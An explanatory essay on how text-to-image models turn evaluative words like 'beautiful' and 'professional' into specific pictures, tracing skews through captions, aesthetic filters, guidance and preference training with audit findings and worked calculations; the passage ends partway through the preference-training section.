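# How generative models picture "beautiful", "professional" and "normal"

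## What evaluative words leave open, and how image models fill the gap

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Well-known examples include OpenAI's DALL-E and GPT Image, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Nano Banana. Many prompts contain evaluative words, such as "beautiful", "professional" or "normal", which judge or rank something without stating the standard. The model still has to produce a specific picture, and its details amount to a standard that the user never gave.

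The prompt "a beautiful woman" asks for a woman whom somebody would find beautiful. It does not specify her skin colour, age, weight or hair, whether she wears a sari or a suit, or whether she stands in a studio or a kitchen. A novelist can write that a beautiful woman came in without describing her further, but a realistic picture has to give her skin some colour.

*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) uses the term "attribute hallucination" for any property in the picture that the prompt did not imply. Its examples include a doctor who is repeatedly shown as a man in a white coat and a wedding cake that is always tall, tiered and white. The term is a little harsh, since a picture of a cake has to show a specific cake, and by this definition nearly every picture contains hallucinations. It is more interesting that the same details recur from picture to picture.

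### Why the word cannot settle the picture

Whether an evaluative word applies to someone depends on a standard, which consists of criteria, a comparison group and a judge. The phrase "a beautiful woman" doesn't specify any of the three.

The philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that the criteria for "good" depend on the noun it describes. Suppose one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together they know it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car this way, because there is no separate fact of its being good for one of them to contribute. Size words work similarly, since a big flea is not a big animal.

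We can work out a fair amount about what a good knife must do from the word "knife". Geach admitted that the step from "man" to "good man" is much harder, though he thought philosophers could manage it. Prompts about people raise the same difficulty, because "woman" doesn't name a job that would give us criteria for a beautiful woman. Geach was writing about "good" and "bad", and not everyone accepts that their meaning always depends on a noun. For example, an opponent of nuclear weapons can call a missile bad while granting that it is an excellent missile. But if the noun doesn't supply the criteria, they must come from somewhere else.

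"Beautiful" depends on a comparison group because, like "tall" and "expensive", it is a gradable adjective, meaning that things can have the property to a greater or lesser degree. *Gradable Adjectives Denote Measure Functions, Not Partial Functions* (Kennedy, 1999) defends an analysis on which "x is expensive" is true when the cost of x reaches a standard that shifts with the context. The Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive compared with dog food or a used Volvo, but cheap compared with other missions to the planets.

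People seldom notice that calling something "beautiful" involves a comparison. In *Aesthetic Adjectives Lack Uniform Behavior*, Liao, McNally and Meskin (2016) showed 45 people objects with questions such as "Is this long?" and "Is this beautiful?", and asked how far they agreed that each question made sense. On a seven-point scale, "long" averaged 4.00 and "beautiful" 5.38. In a 450-million-word collection of American English, they found no cases of "beautiful for a" followed by a noun naming the comparison group. Their example from Twitter, "beautiful for an older woman", suggests a reason, because it implies that the woman would not count as beautiful without the qualification. They conclude that "beautiful" depends on a comparison group, but that people usually bring this group with them rather than take it from the situation. A user can therefore type "a beautiful woman" and feel that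 the request is complete, even though the group in the user's mind contains only young women.

Evaluative words also leave open who is judging. Two people can study the same two faces and disagree about which is more beautiful, whereas they could not disagree about which of two people is taller once they knew both heights. They can disagree about beauty because, as McNally and Stojanovic point out in *Aesthetic Adjectives*, it rests on many criteria that speakers weigh differently. There is also no external scale to settle the matter.

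Linguists differ over whether a judge is part of the meaning of evaluative words. Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, argued that "the chili is tasty" is true or false relative to a person. If John says it and Mary says "No, it isn't", they contradict each other, yet each can be right from their own standpoint. Lasersohn deliberately left "beautiful" out of the theory. McNally and Stojanovic hold that it works differently from "tasty", because "the vase is beautiful to me" sounds odd, and that it expresses approval without referring to anyone's experience. On either account, somebody has to weigh clear skin against an expressive face, and the prompt doesn't specify who that is.

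Evaluative words also differ in how much they describe. Philosophers call a word "thick" if it both describes and judges, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces to Bernard Williams's 1985 book. "Selfish" is thick because a selfish act must put oneself before others, whereas "bad" is thin because it describes almost nothing about what happened. "Beautiful" is fairly thin in an image prompt because it praises a person's looks without naming any feature of them. "Professional" is thicker because it also suggests paid work, competence and certain clothes. Many thick words reflect the conventions of a particular society, as "chaste" reflects a particular sexual morality, so the clothes that "professional" suggests may be those worn in one country's offices. "Normal" can mean either "usual" or "as things should be".

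Philosophers still argue over whether the approval a thick word conveys is part of its meaning or only of how people use it. A model trained on captions learns only from usage, which already mixes description with approval.

### From prompt to picture

Five steps connect the captions people write with the picture a user receives. They appear here in the order developers usually add them, but in the finished system, prompt rewriting runs first.

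1. Developers collect captioned images. Stable Diffusion learned from about 2.3 billion image-caption pairs from the web and later from 600 million images that an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores pictures for beauty, had helped to select, according to Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *A Friendly Face*. Captions record what somebody thought worth mentioning. In one collection that Fraser and her colleagues discuss, people seldom mentioned a baby's race unless the baby was Black or Asian. White babies were unmarked, that is, so ordinary to the writers that their race went without saying.

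2. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer the picture. Developers usually train it beforehand on material from the internet, so those numbers reflect the company a word keeps there. If the encoder ties "doctor" mainly to men, the skew is present before any drawing starts, as Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, explain in a survey of the field.

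3. The generator makes the image. In the common design it starts from random noise and turns it into a picture step by step, using the encoder's numbers as a guide. Fresh noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. A setting called guidance pushes the picture to fit the prompt more strongly, at the cost of variety.

4. In preference training, developers gather people's choices between pictures, train a preference model to predict those choices, and adjust the generator so that its pictures score higher.

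5. In prompt rewriting, a language model expands the user's prompt before the image model receives it. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) gives the example of "a cab driver", which became a long paragraph about sunlight on "his weathered face", a worn leather jacket and khaki pants. The user had left the driver's sex open, and the image model received a request for a man.

It is hard to say how much each step contributes. Smith and colleagues say the generator exaggerates skews in the data. They also suspect the compression that many models use to save computing time, because it may discard fine detail that is rare in the training images, such as some skin tones. They infer this from how the parts work, and in 2023 Fraser and her colleagues still listed the origin of the bias as an open question.

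*DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence on the generator. It compared slow image models with faster replacements in 14 pairs, using prompts for 48 everyday objects that didn't specify a colour. The replacements often favoured different colours. Two produced less grey and more warm colour than the slow model, and another did the opposite. Each picture still looked plausible and matched the prompt. A user who switches to the fast version of a model may therefore see ordinary cars in different colours, without warning.

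### Default and word effect

A default is what a model produces most often for a feature that the prompt does not mention. Identifying one takes many pictures from the same prompt, because a single picture of a light-skinned woman could come from almost any mix of skin tones and genders.

To find out what an evaluative word contributes, one compares two prompts that differ only in that word. The word effect is the resulting change in how often a feature appears:

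word effect = P(feature | word, noun) − P(feature | noun)

P(feature | noun) is the probability of the feature when the prompt contains only the noun. In an invented example, a model makes 100 pictures for "woman" and 100 for "beautiful woman", and someone sorts them by skin tone.

| Skin tone | "woman" | "beautiful woman" | Word effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60 | 85 | +25 points |
| Medium | 30 | 12 | −18 points |
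| Dark | 10 | 3 | −7 points |

Adding "beautiful" to the prompt raises the share of women shown with light skin from 60 to 85 per cent. The word's effect is therefore 25 points, which the 85 per cent figure alone would overstate. Percentage points can also obscure a large relative change in a small group. The share with dark skin falls by only seven points, but that makes dark-skinned women less than a third as common as they were without the word.

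A fall in entropy measures the loss of variety as a single number. Entropy is the sum of each category's share times the base-2 logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed: H = −Σ p log₂ p. Three equally common skin tones would give about 1.58 bits, and a model that drew only one would give zero. In the example, entropy falls from about 1.30 bits to 0.72.

Entropy does not show which group gained. If "beautiful woman" had given 3 light, 12 medium and 85 dark, entropy would also have been 0.72. In 67 of the 1,152 comparisons by Yin and colleagues, entropy barely changed even though at least 30 per cent of the probability shifted from some colours to others. An audit that reports entropy should also report the shares.

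Two batches of pictures from the same model will also differ a little by chance, and any measure that adds up differences will count this as a shift. When Yin and colleagues simulated pairs with identical underlying distributions and 64 images on each side, the uncorrected distance still averaged about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They therefore estimate how far the slow model differs from itself and subtract that amount. In the skin-tone example, with 100 pictures per prompt, the 25-point effect has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way.

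The subtraction also uses the plain prompt as a baseline, and that prompt may not be neutral. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) compared pictures of objects from plain prompts with pictures from prompts that added a demographic cue. The plain versions mostly resembled those for middle-aged people, white people and men. An evaluative word may therefore show a small effect because the noun alone had already produced most of the skew.

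### How researchers build an audit

In an audit, researchers give a model many controlled prompts and count features of the resulting images. They must write a prompt template, decide how many images to generate from each prompt, find people or programs to label them, and choose a benchmark to compare the counts with.

*A Friendly Face* is an early and clear example of testing image models on adjectives. Fraser and colleagues took 16 pairs of opposed traits from a theory of stereotypes in social psychology, including powerful and powerless, modern and traditional, and friendly and unfriendly. In October 2022, they ran the prompt "portrait of a (adjective) person" with each adjective on DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Each system made 12 pictures per adjective and 24 for "portrait of a person", a total of 408 pictures per system. Two of the systems often produced paintings or black-and-white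 pictures from the basic prompt, so for those the researchers added the name of a colour film, Kodak Portra 400.

The three authors coded every picture for perceived gender, skin colour and age, and averaged their answers. Agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 for gender but only from 0.54 to 0.64 for skin colour, partly because the lighting varied. In a few pictures at least one coder found no cue, for instance because the person faced away from the camera. A model can leave a feature unspecified in this way, though the word "portrait" made this less likely, and no feature was hidden in more than 11 per cent of any system's pictures.

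For the plain prompt, all three systems leaned towards lighter skin and strongly towards youth. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion produced mostly women, and DALL-E produced mostly men. Some adjectives shifted the results as surveys of North American stereotypes would predict. In Midjourney, words for power and status produced more men, and words for the lack of them produced more women. But in DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, words such as "threatening" were associated with lighter skin, contrary to the prediction. "Poor" tended to produce darker-skinned men in all three systems, and "likable" produced younger people.

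The systems tested are now four years old, and Fraser and colleagues called their results preliminary even at the time. With 12 pictures for the adjective and 24 for the baseline, the invented 25-point effect above would have a margin of error of about 28 points, so the study could fail to establish even a large shift in skin colour from a single adjective. To get larger samples, Fraser and colleagues pooled all the adjectives at one end of a dimension and compared them with all those at the other end, but this cancels out anything both ends share. For example, Stable Diffusion drew mostly women for "a person" and mostly men once the prompts contained trait words, and comparing "powerful" with "powerless" cannot detect that change.

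The design has lasted better than the findings. *Draw an Ugly Person* (2025), for example, applied it to words connected with ugliness. The coding has changed most, since models that read images now often do it instead of people. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two such models to judge whether each picture showed the stereotypical attribute, the opposite one or neither. On the same pictures, one model found the stereotype in 52.5 per cent and the other in 37.0 per cent, mainly because the second chose "neither" far more often. They chose opposite attributes for only 0.8 per cent. Twelve human raters, who scored 100 scenes on a scale from 0 to 5, put the pictures in the same order as the models did. Automated coding therefore seems fairly reliable for showing which way pictures lean, but the size of the lean it finds depends on which model does the coding.

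The choice of benchmark is partly a moral one. Smith and colleagues distinguish audits that aim for equal shares for every group from audits that aim for real-world shares, such as the proportion of women among working engineers. One earlier study using the second benchmark found only 8 of 43 occupations within five per cent of United States workforce figures. For "beautiful" there are no real-world shares to match, because no census records who is beautiful. This is a good reason to start from the word effect, which is measured against the same model's output without the word.

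### Default, stereotype and amplification

A default is a fact about how often something appears in a model's output. It need not involve a belief about a group of people, as the white wedding cake shows. A stereotype is a belief that links a group to a trait, role or setting, and it exists in society whether or not any model draws it.

Dai and colleagues took 4,705 stereotypes from collections written to test language models, turned each into a scene, and had the image model Qwen-Image draw it without naming the group. Only about a third of the scenes leaned towards the stereotype. A list of society's prejudices is therefore a poor guide to what a model will draw, partly because some attributes, such as sexual orientation, are rarely visible in a picture.

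The researchers then kept only the 1,831 scenes in which they had found a skew. The 52.5 per cent above refers to those scenes, so it is not a rate for prompts in general. The newer commercial systems did little better on these scenes. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how stereotypical a picture is, GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16, against 3.39 for Qwen-Image. All four systems in the study drew a white couple for a prompt about a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony.

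Amplification is a gap between a model's outputs and its training data. In a case that Smith and colleagues cite, women made up 25 per cent of the training images for "engineer" but about 10 per cent of the images the model produced. Establishing amplification requires counting both the training images and the outputs, which outsiders cannot do when a company keeps its data private.

In the invented example, if 85 per cent of the training images captioned "beautiful woman" show light skin, the model has reproduced the share in its training data, and the word effect of 25 points involves no amplification. If the share is 70 per cent, the model has added 15 points, and balancing the captions might remove only part of the skew.

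## How training data gives a word its look

The share of light-skinned women among training pictures captioned "beautiful woman" depends on who wrote the captions and who decided which pictures were good enough to keep.

### What captions leave out

People tend to mention what strikes them as unusual. Some English nouns follow the same pattern. For example, "lion" can mean either the species or the male, while the word for the female, "lioness", adds an ending. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested whether CLIP, a model that connects pictures with text, had learned this pattern from captions.

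OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the English-language web. One half of the model turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for text. Training moves each picture's numbers closer to those of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so the distance between the two lists later indicates how well a caption fits. Several versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text half as their text encoder. Some newer systems don't use CLIP, so findings about it may not apply to them. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes an image model that uses a small language model as its text encoder.

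Wolfe and Caliskan used 86,744 pictures of faces from FairFace, a collection that covers seven racial or ethnic groups fairly evenly. For each picture, they compared the label "a photo of a person" with seven labels that named a group, such as "a photo of a Black person". The plain label came first for 47.9 per cent of white faces, just under 17 per cent of Middle Eastern faces, and 5 per cent or less of faces in each of the other five groups.

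Similar tests gave a smaller gap for gender and a large one for age. The plain label ranked above the gender labels for 26.7 per cent of men and 15.2 per cent of women. It ranked above the age labels for more than half of the people in their thirties and forties, but for only 6.7 per cent of those over 70. Age labels also started to rank higher at a younger age for women. Among people in their fifties, the plain label still ranked above the age labels for 47.4 per cent of the men, but for only 25.3 per cent of the women.

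These tests go from pictures to words, the reverse of what an image model does. A plain label such as "person" may fit white faces well because people seldom write "white" in their captions. That doesn't mean "person" must produce a white face, but it makes one likely, since little in the encoder's training links the bare noun to anyone else.

A later check supports only part of the result. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) gave CLIP two labels for each white face, one plain and one with the word "white". The plain label was the better match for 51 and 54 per cent of the faces in two collections and for 33 per cent in a third. The first two figures are close to an even split, and in the third collection the label with "white" matched most faces better. The difference between groups was better supported, since in two of the collections the plain label was the better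 match much less often for the other groups than for white faces.

Developers can now avoid web captions by having a model write new ones, as Baidu does for all its training pictures, but the new captions may still leave out that a person is white. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), models that wrote about matched pictures of Black and white people often used "Black" and "African-American" for the Black people but did not use "white" or "Caucasian" for the white people. Those models are two years old and Baidu uses a different captioner, but any captioner that learned from human captions could have learned the same omission.

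### Who gets called beautiful or professional

Captions can link a word only to people who appear in the training collection. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find and label nearly 200 million people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. The software labelled 42 per cent of them as men and 35 per cent as women. It labelled 28 per cent as white, about four times the share of the next-largest racial group, and found no clear sign of race in more than half. The race labels are rough, as agreement between the software and human annotators was 0.64, where 1 is perfect, and agreement among the annotators themselves was only 0.65.

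The tone of the captions also varied with who was in the picture. Among captions with a detectable tone, 33 per cent of those for men were negative, compared with 21 per cent for women. People labelled Middle Eastern appeared beside crime words about three times as often as their share of the collection would predict, people labelled Black about one and a half times as often, and White people 22 per cent less often.

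Girrbach and colleagues also used model-written descriptions of each person to find the topics most distinctive of each group. These included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers for white women, and ageing, ice hockey and management for white men. Topics for Black women included skin and beauty, but also poverty and hunger. If a model learns "beautiful" from pictures of pageants and "professional" from pictures of managers, many of its examples of both words will show white people.

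One of the sample descriptions shows how "professional" can become associated with a particular look. It describes a woman with long, straight black hair in a dark blazer and white collared shirt, against a plain background, with the note that the picture appears to be "a professional headshot". The word describes the type of photograph, not how well she does her job, but a model trained on many such captions will still connect it with the blazer and the backdrop.

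The link between "beautiful" and whiteness is not consistent. *Beyond Algorithmic Bias* (2021) examined the labels that Google's search-by-image service attached to pictures of faces. The service applied "beautiful" more often to women than to men, to younger people than to older people, and to Black and Indian faces than to white ones. Perhaps people who post such pictures tend to write "beautiful Black woman" in full. If so, those captions would affect how a model pictures that full phrase more than how it pictures "beautiful woman" by itself.

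*T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort pairs such as flowers with pleasant words. The adapted version, the Text-to-Image Association Test, starts with pictures from a plain prompt. It then creates two comparison sets, one with pleasant words added to the prompt and one with unpleasant words, and measures which set the plain pictures resemble more. If adding "pleasant" hardly changes the picture, the plain version was already close to the pleasant one.

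The test used Stable Diffusion 2.1, with ten pictures per prompt. Pictures of flowers were much closer to the pleasant set than pictures of insects, by 1.49 standard deviations, and pictures of straight people were closer to it than pictures of gay people, by 1.11. Typical European American and African American names showed no reliable difference. Dark skin was closer to "pleasant" than light skin by 1.24, the opposite of the expected result. CLIP measured the resemblance, so its own associations affected every score, and the comparison covered the whole picture, including the setting and light. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had learned one general link between light skin and everything good.

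*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) compared 43 CLIP models with people's ratings of 1,004 computer-generated faces. At least 30 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, had rated each face on 34 attributes. The researchers measured how closely each model's ranking of the faces matched the human ranking. For "attractive", the average rank correlation was 0.28 for models trained on 80 million pictures and 0.50 for those trained on about 400 million. It was no higher, at 0.48, for models trained on more than two billion.

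Across all 34 attributes, the models matched the raters most closely where the raters agreed most with one another. This makes sense, because web captions are more consistent about judgements that many people share. For beauty, this suggests that an encoder learns widely shared tastes and little of the rest.

Wolfe and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same ratings and used it to score portraits by Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo. The portraits from the prompt for a white person scored about 0.95 standard deviations higher for attractiveness than those from the prompt for a Black person, though neither prompt mentioned looks. There were only 25 pictures of each kind, and the scores reflect the taste of the Amazon raters.

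Girrbach and colleagues measured how much of a word's gender skew in the training data carries over into generated pictures. They took 3,710 words for kinds of people and had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw 100 pictures for each. They compared the proportion of women in the output with the proportion in training pictures whose captions contained the word. A straight-line fit accounted for 63 to 64 per cent of the variation between words. For CLIP, the figure was between 57 and 71 per cent, depending on the test pictures.

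That is a strong relationship, but it describes differences across thousands of words, so it doesn't show that captions cause 60 per cent of the skew for "beautiful". The fit was worse for a word list with more adjectives, probably because adjectives often describe things other than people. A caption containing "beautiful" may describe a beach or a kitchen. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with images of people who were not white. The evidence that captions shape the output is therefore strongest for occupations and gender, and weaker for skin colour and words of praise.

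### What the beauty filter keeps

A model learns only from the captioned pictures that its developers keep. In 2021 Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, founded the non-profit LAION, which later collected 5.86 billion captioned pictures from the web. Schuhmann also built the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small network that uses CLIP's numbers for a picture to estimate how much people would like it, from 1 to 10. About 1.2 billion pictures with English captions scored 4.5 or more, and about 625,000 of these, or one in 1,900, scored 6.5 or more. Stability AI used the predictor to help choose pictures for the early versions of Stable Diffusion, and researchers often use the pictures that scored 6.5 or more to refine image models.

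A filter of this kind affects the training pictures for every caption, including those captioned "woman" as well as "beautiful woman", so comparing the two prompts can miss much of its influence.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined what the predictor lets through. They began with the captions, using pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

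PMI(word, kept) = log [ P(word and kept) / (P(word) × P(kept)) ]

The fraction is how often a word and a high score occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. If a word appears in 1 per cent of all captions and 2 per cent of those in the top set, the fraction is 2 and the PMI is positive. A word that the filter tends to remove has a negative PMI.

"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of the identity words tested, and appeared in 15,706 captions in the top set. Pictures whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ people were more likely to be left out. "Gay" remained in 102 captions, "transgender" in nine and "non-binary" in none. Among religions, words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians ranked higher than words for Jews and Muslims. Words for Asian and African people ranked higher than those for Latino, Caucasian or European people.

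Captions seldom say that a person is white, so counting words can't show how many white people the filter kept, and the result for Europeans is less surprising than it looks. "White" is also a poor search term because it describes dresses and walls too. It had the same PMI, −0.95, as "Latino" and its variants, which means that both occurred roughly 40 to 50 per cent as often as chance would predict, depending on the base of the logarithm. But "white" appeared in 9,617 captions in the top set, and the Latino terms appeared in 26.

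To avoid relying on captions, Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. Asian Art had the most, with 60, but it is a large department, and the departments rank differently by the share of their pictures that scored this high.

| Department | Pictures | Scored 6.5 or more | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
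| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 | 153 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 49 | 40 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 15 | 22 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 | 20 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 13 | 2 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 0 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 | 0 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 0 |

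A European painting was nearly eight times as likely as an Asian work to reach the threshold. The Asian works that qualified also came from a narrow range of artists, with two nineteenth-century Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, accounting for 55 of the museum's 177 top pictures. No Islamic or Greek and Roman works qualified, and chance doesn't explain this, because at the museum's average rate about nine Islamic works and 21 Greek and Roman ones would have.

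Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" here, meaning that the predictor ranks the world's art by white, Western taste. They also acknowledge a plainer explanation, that the predictor gives low scores to photographs of objects. Much in the table supports this. European sculpture and decorative arts did almost as badly as Egyptian art, and the museum's medieval department and its arms and armour had no successes either. Under either explanation, the filter removes pictures that a developer would need to train a model to depict Islamic metalwork.

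The third test used WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 works, mostly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. About 12 per cent of the cityscapes reached 6.5, compared with 5 per cent of the portraits and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets, 208 reached 6.5, compared with one of Picasso's 762.

Taylor and colleagues link the high scores for women to the "male gaze", the idea that Western art has shown women for the pleasure of male viewers. The WikiArt data supports that reading less than the captions do, since only three of its 1,923 nudes scored 6.5 or higher.

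### Whose scores trained the predictor

The predictor learned from three sets of scored pictures, which Taylor and colleagues traced through old web pages, code and an unlisted video.

The largest dataset contained 255,530 photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language photography competition site, with an average of 210 votes each. Between 2002 and 2012, members voted on how well each photograph met the theme of a contest, such as skyscapes. The computer scientists who gathered the votes warned that contests on themes such as fear drew lower scores, and that unconventional photographs divided the voters. Schuhmann trained on the average score, so a picture that everybody found mediocre could count the same as one that half the voters loved and half hated.

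The second set had 146,372 AI-generated pictures, which 294 volunteers from AI art communities rated in 2022. Most pictures got a single rating, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4 per cent of the ratings. According to the set's documentation, the volunteers presumably lived mostly in the United States and Europe, and their taste would lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy". The last set had 26,730 pictures of logos and other designs with text, rated by 18 people.

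Schuhmann weighted the three sets equally in the training mix and said in the video that this looked best to his "subjective taste". He also asked for volunteers to improve the predictor. He seems to have regarded it as a rough first attempt, but much of the field then adopted it. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a successor.

### Photographs, anime or something else

A score that developers treat as a measure of beauty may track a simpler property, which Taylor and colleagues suggest is photorealism. Most of the training pictures were photographs, and realistic paintings scored much higher than abstract ones. The researchers would prefer several descriptive measures to a single beauty score.

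A team at Baidu, by contrast, compared several predictors on a small selection of pictures and reported that LAION's gave disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots. The team also says that LAION's predictor overrates AI-generated pictures, and blames training data from AI art communities. Taylor and colleagues found that about 34 per cent of the predictor's training data was AI-generated pictures and about 60 per cent was photographs, so the Baidu team's explanation can only be partial.

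The snapshots are consistent with the photorealism theory, because even bad photographs are photographs, but anime and the Japanese woodblock prints are not. The prints look nothing like photographs, yet they made up 60 of the museum's 177 top pictures. Impressionist paintings also had a slightly higher median score than realist ones, at 5.89 against 5.87. A preference for recognisable scenes and people would fit all of this better than a preference for photographic detail. This is a guess, though, because Baidu's evidence on anime and snapshots consists of a few examples, and neither team varied realism while holding the subject constant.

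Baidu also tested the predictors on 1,000 pictures ranked by people with backgrounds in art, design and photography. LAION's scores had a rank correlation of 0.29 with those rankings, and the scores from Baidu's own predictor reached 0.74. Baidu had trained its predictor on judgements collected in a similar way, so the test favoured it. But 0.29 is still low for a tool that many developers have used to choose training images.

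Little is known about the filters behind most current systems. Stability AI's 2024 description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only "filtered publicly available data" and synthetic data. Baidu discloses more. It sorts its pictures into 10,000 categories, scores each picture with its own predictor, and shows the model higher-scoring pictures more often. It also gives more weight to categories whose pictures score well on average, so even a good picture gets less weight if Baidu's raters find its subject dull.

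To train that predictor, Baidu asked people which of two pictures looked better. In each round, it paired pictures that had ranked similarly so far, as in a chess tournament. The raters first had to pass a test of aesthetic judgement. Baidu says that sensitivity to beauty varies a lot between people and that training alone can't reliably improve it. The test presumably makes the labels more consistent, but it also let whoever wrote it influence the standard of beauty before any pictures were compared. Baidu has released the predictor, so outsiders can run the museum test on it.

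### How guidance enlarges a skew

The last step takes place when the user asks for a picture. Guidance, the setting that makes a picture fit its prompt more strongly, can turn a moderate association in the captions into a nearly uniform result. In its ideal form it draws pictures from this distribution:

p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x) · [p(x | c) / p(x)]^w

Here x is a picture, c is the prompt, p(x) is how common the picture is overall, and p(x | c) is how common it is among pictures with that caption. The fraction is large for pictures that are much more common with that caption than overall. The exponent w is the strength of guidance, and the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With w = 1, the formula gives p(x | c), the distribution of pictures with that caption.

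Suppose a feature, such as light skin, appears in 50 per cent of all pictures and 70 per cent of those captioned "beautiful". With w = 3, pictures with the feature get a weight of 0.5 × (0.7 / 0.5)³ = 1.372, and pictures without it get 0.5 × (0.3 / 0.5)³ = 0.108. The feature's share of the total weight is then 1.372 / (1.372 + 0.108), or about 93 per cent.

| Guidance (w) | Share of pictures with the feature |
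|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 7.5 | 99.8% |

The final row uses the setting at which Wang and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Guidance amplifies traits that are more common in the captioned pictures than in the rest, whether or not most captioned pictures have them. If light skin were equally common with and without the caption, the fraction would be 1 and guidance would not change its share. If it appeared in 80 per cent of all pictures but 70 per cent of the captioned ones, guidance at w = 3 would reduce its share from 70 to about 44 per cent.

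Real samplers only approximate the distribution in the formula, because they work on half-finished pictures and never calculate the probability of a finished one. At each step from noise to image, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. The example also assumes that all pictures with light skin fit the caption equally well, but in practice some will fit it badly for other reasons. The 93 per cent illustrates how strong the effect could be and is not a forecast for any product.

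Wang and colleagues found that pictures of most occupations leaned further towards one gender than the text encoder's scores for the same prompts. "Computer programmer" was almost neutral in the text, at −0.004, and leaned towards men in the pictures, at 0.019. "Chef" leaned towards women in the text but towards men in the pictures, which exaggeration alone cannot explain. They kept guidance at 7.5 throughout, so the comparison can't separate the effect of guidance from that of the generator. It also compares similarities between texts with similarities between pictures, which may not share a scale.

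Users of faster models may have no guidance setting to turn down. Baidu trains the quick version of ERNIE-Image partly to match the guided output of slower models, which builds the exaggeration into the model. Changing the training data would then be a more practical remedy. By the formula, if developers lowered the feature's share among the captioned pictures from 70 to 60 per cent, its share in the output at w = 3 would fall from 93 to 77 per cent.

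## How training on human preferences narrows the result

Guidance exaggerates links that are already in the captions, while preference training adds the taste of people who compared finished pictures for the developer. Preference training is now common. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reviews the release documents of 18 downloadable image models on LMArena, a website where visitors compare the outputs of two models. As of August 2026, ten had gone through some form of preference training, three had not, and the other five were unclear from the documents.

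### How 60 per cent becomes 98

A preference model predicts which of two pictures for the same prompt raters will choose, and it does so by giving each picture a score. Several of the best-known preference models for images look different on paper, but Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, show that they share an objective with the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

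Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two pictures, and only the gap between them matters. Suppose A and B show different looks for "a beautiful woman" but are otherwise equally good, and 60 per cent of raters choose A. The odds are then 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41.

The developer next adjusts the generator so that its pictures score higher. If nothing held it back, the best strategy would be to draw the top-scoring look every time, so developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model:

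maximise: average score − β × departure from the original model

The departure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely the new model makes each picture than the old one did. The penalty weight β sets how much that counts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution:

new share ∝ original share × e^(score / β)

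If the original generator drew A and B equally often and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.405 / 0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 57.7. A's share rises to 57.7 / 58.7, about 98 per cent. Four in ten raters preferred B, but users would see it in fewer than two pictures out of 100.

| Penalty weight (β) | Share of A, starting from 50% | Share of A, starting from 70% |
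|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99% |

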